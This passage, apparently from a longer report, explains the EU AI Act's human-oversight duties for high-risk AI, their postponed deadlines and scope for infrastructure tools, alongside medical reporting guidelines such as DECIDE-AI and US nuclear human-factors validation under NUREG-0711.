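The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The provider, usually the company that develops a system, must deliver it in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as far as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
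- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The article doesn't prescribe a joint test or any measurement of how often people override wrong answers. Morey, Rayo and Woods criticise it for calling for human oversight without examining how AI affects human decisions. Awareness is also a modest goal, since a warning alone didn't stop most of the engineering students in the life-support simulation from missing the aid's first failure. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, say responsibility is divided asymmetrically between the provider and the organisation using the system.

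These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, infrastructure systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

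Many suggestion tools may fall outside the high-risk class. The infrastructure category covers road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it doesn't include a spacecraft or the chemical plant in the pump example. Under draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, a system must also be a "safety component" that directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. McCann FitzGerald notes that a government must also have designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity.

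The tools discussed here are close to the boundary between high-risk and out-of-scope software. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classes software as high-risk if it detects anomalies in an electricity grid to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdown. Software that flags grid anomalies for an operator to check, as added information for her decisions, is out of scope because it has no direct safety function. Tools for managing trouble tickets are also out of scope. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, and keeping a person in charge doesn't change that classification.

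Providers must assess whether a high-risk system complies with the EU AI Act before putting it into service. Many of the technical standards that would explain how were still in preparation in May 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or uses a general-purpose language model for a high-risk purpose, can take on the provider's duties. After release, providers must monitor their systems under a written plan. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

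Medicine has more specific guidance on studying people and software together. In May 2022, Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a guideline for reporting early clinical trials of AI that supports decisions, after a consensus process with 151 experts. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* summarises its four concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Its checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. The guideline isn't a law and doesn't set a pass mark.

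Its steering group argued in a letter to *Nature Medicine* that nobody can assume doctors will follow an algorithm's recommendations. HealthExec reported that the group wanted developers to test safety in phases, as in drug trials, while the software is influencing decisions. Going straight to a large trial would expose many patients to an unknown risk. For those larger trials, a separate guideline, CONSORT-AI, covers how people interact with the AI and how researchers analyse its errors, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

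The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that safety rules in the United States depend on the industry. For nuclear plants, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use the guide NUREG-0711 to review the human-factors side of a licence application. Its third revision, from 2012, isn't specific to AI, but it contains the nearest thing in this group of rules to a test of people and technology together. During integrated system validation, operating crews work through scenarios on a realistic simulator, and reviewers check whether the equipment, software and people together meet the plant's performance requirements. The scenarios can include failed instruments and displays, and a plant could add a wrong suggested cause.
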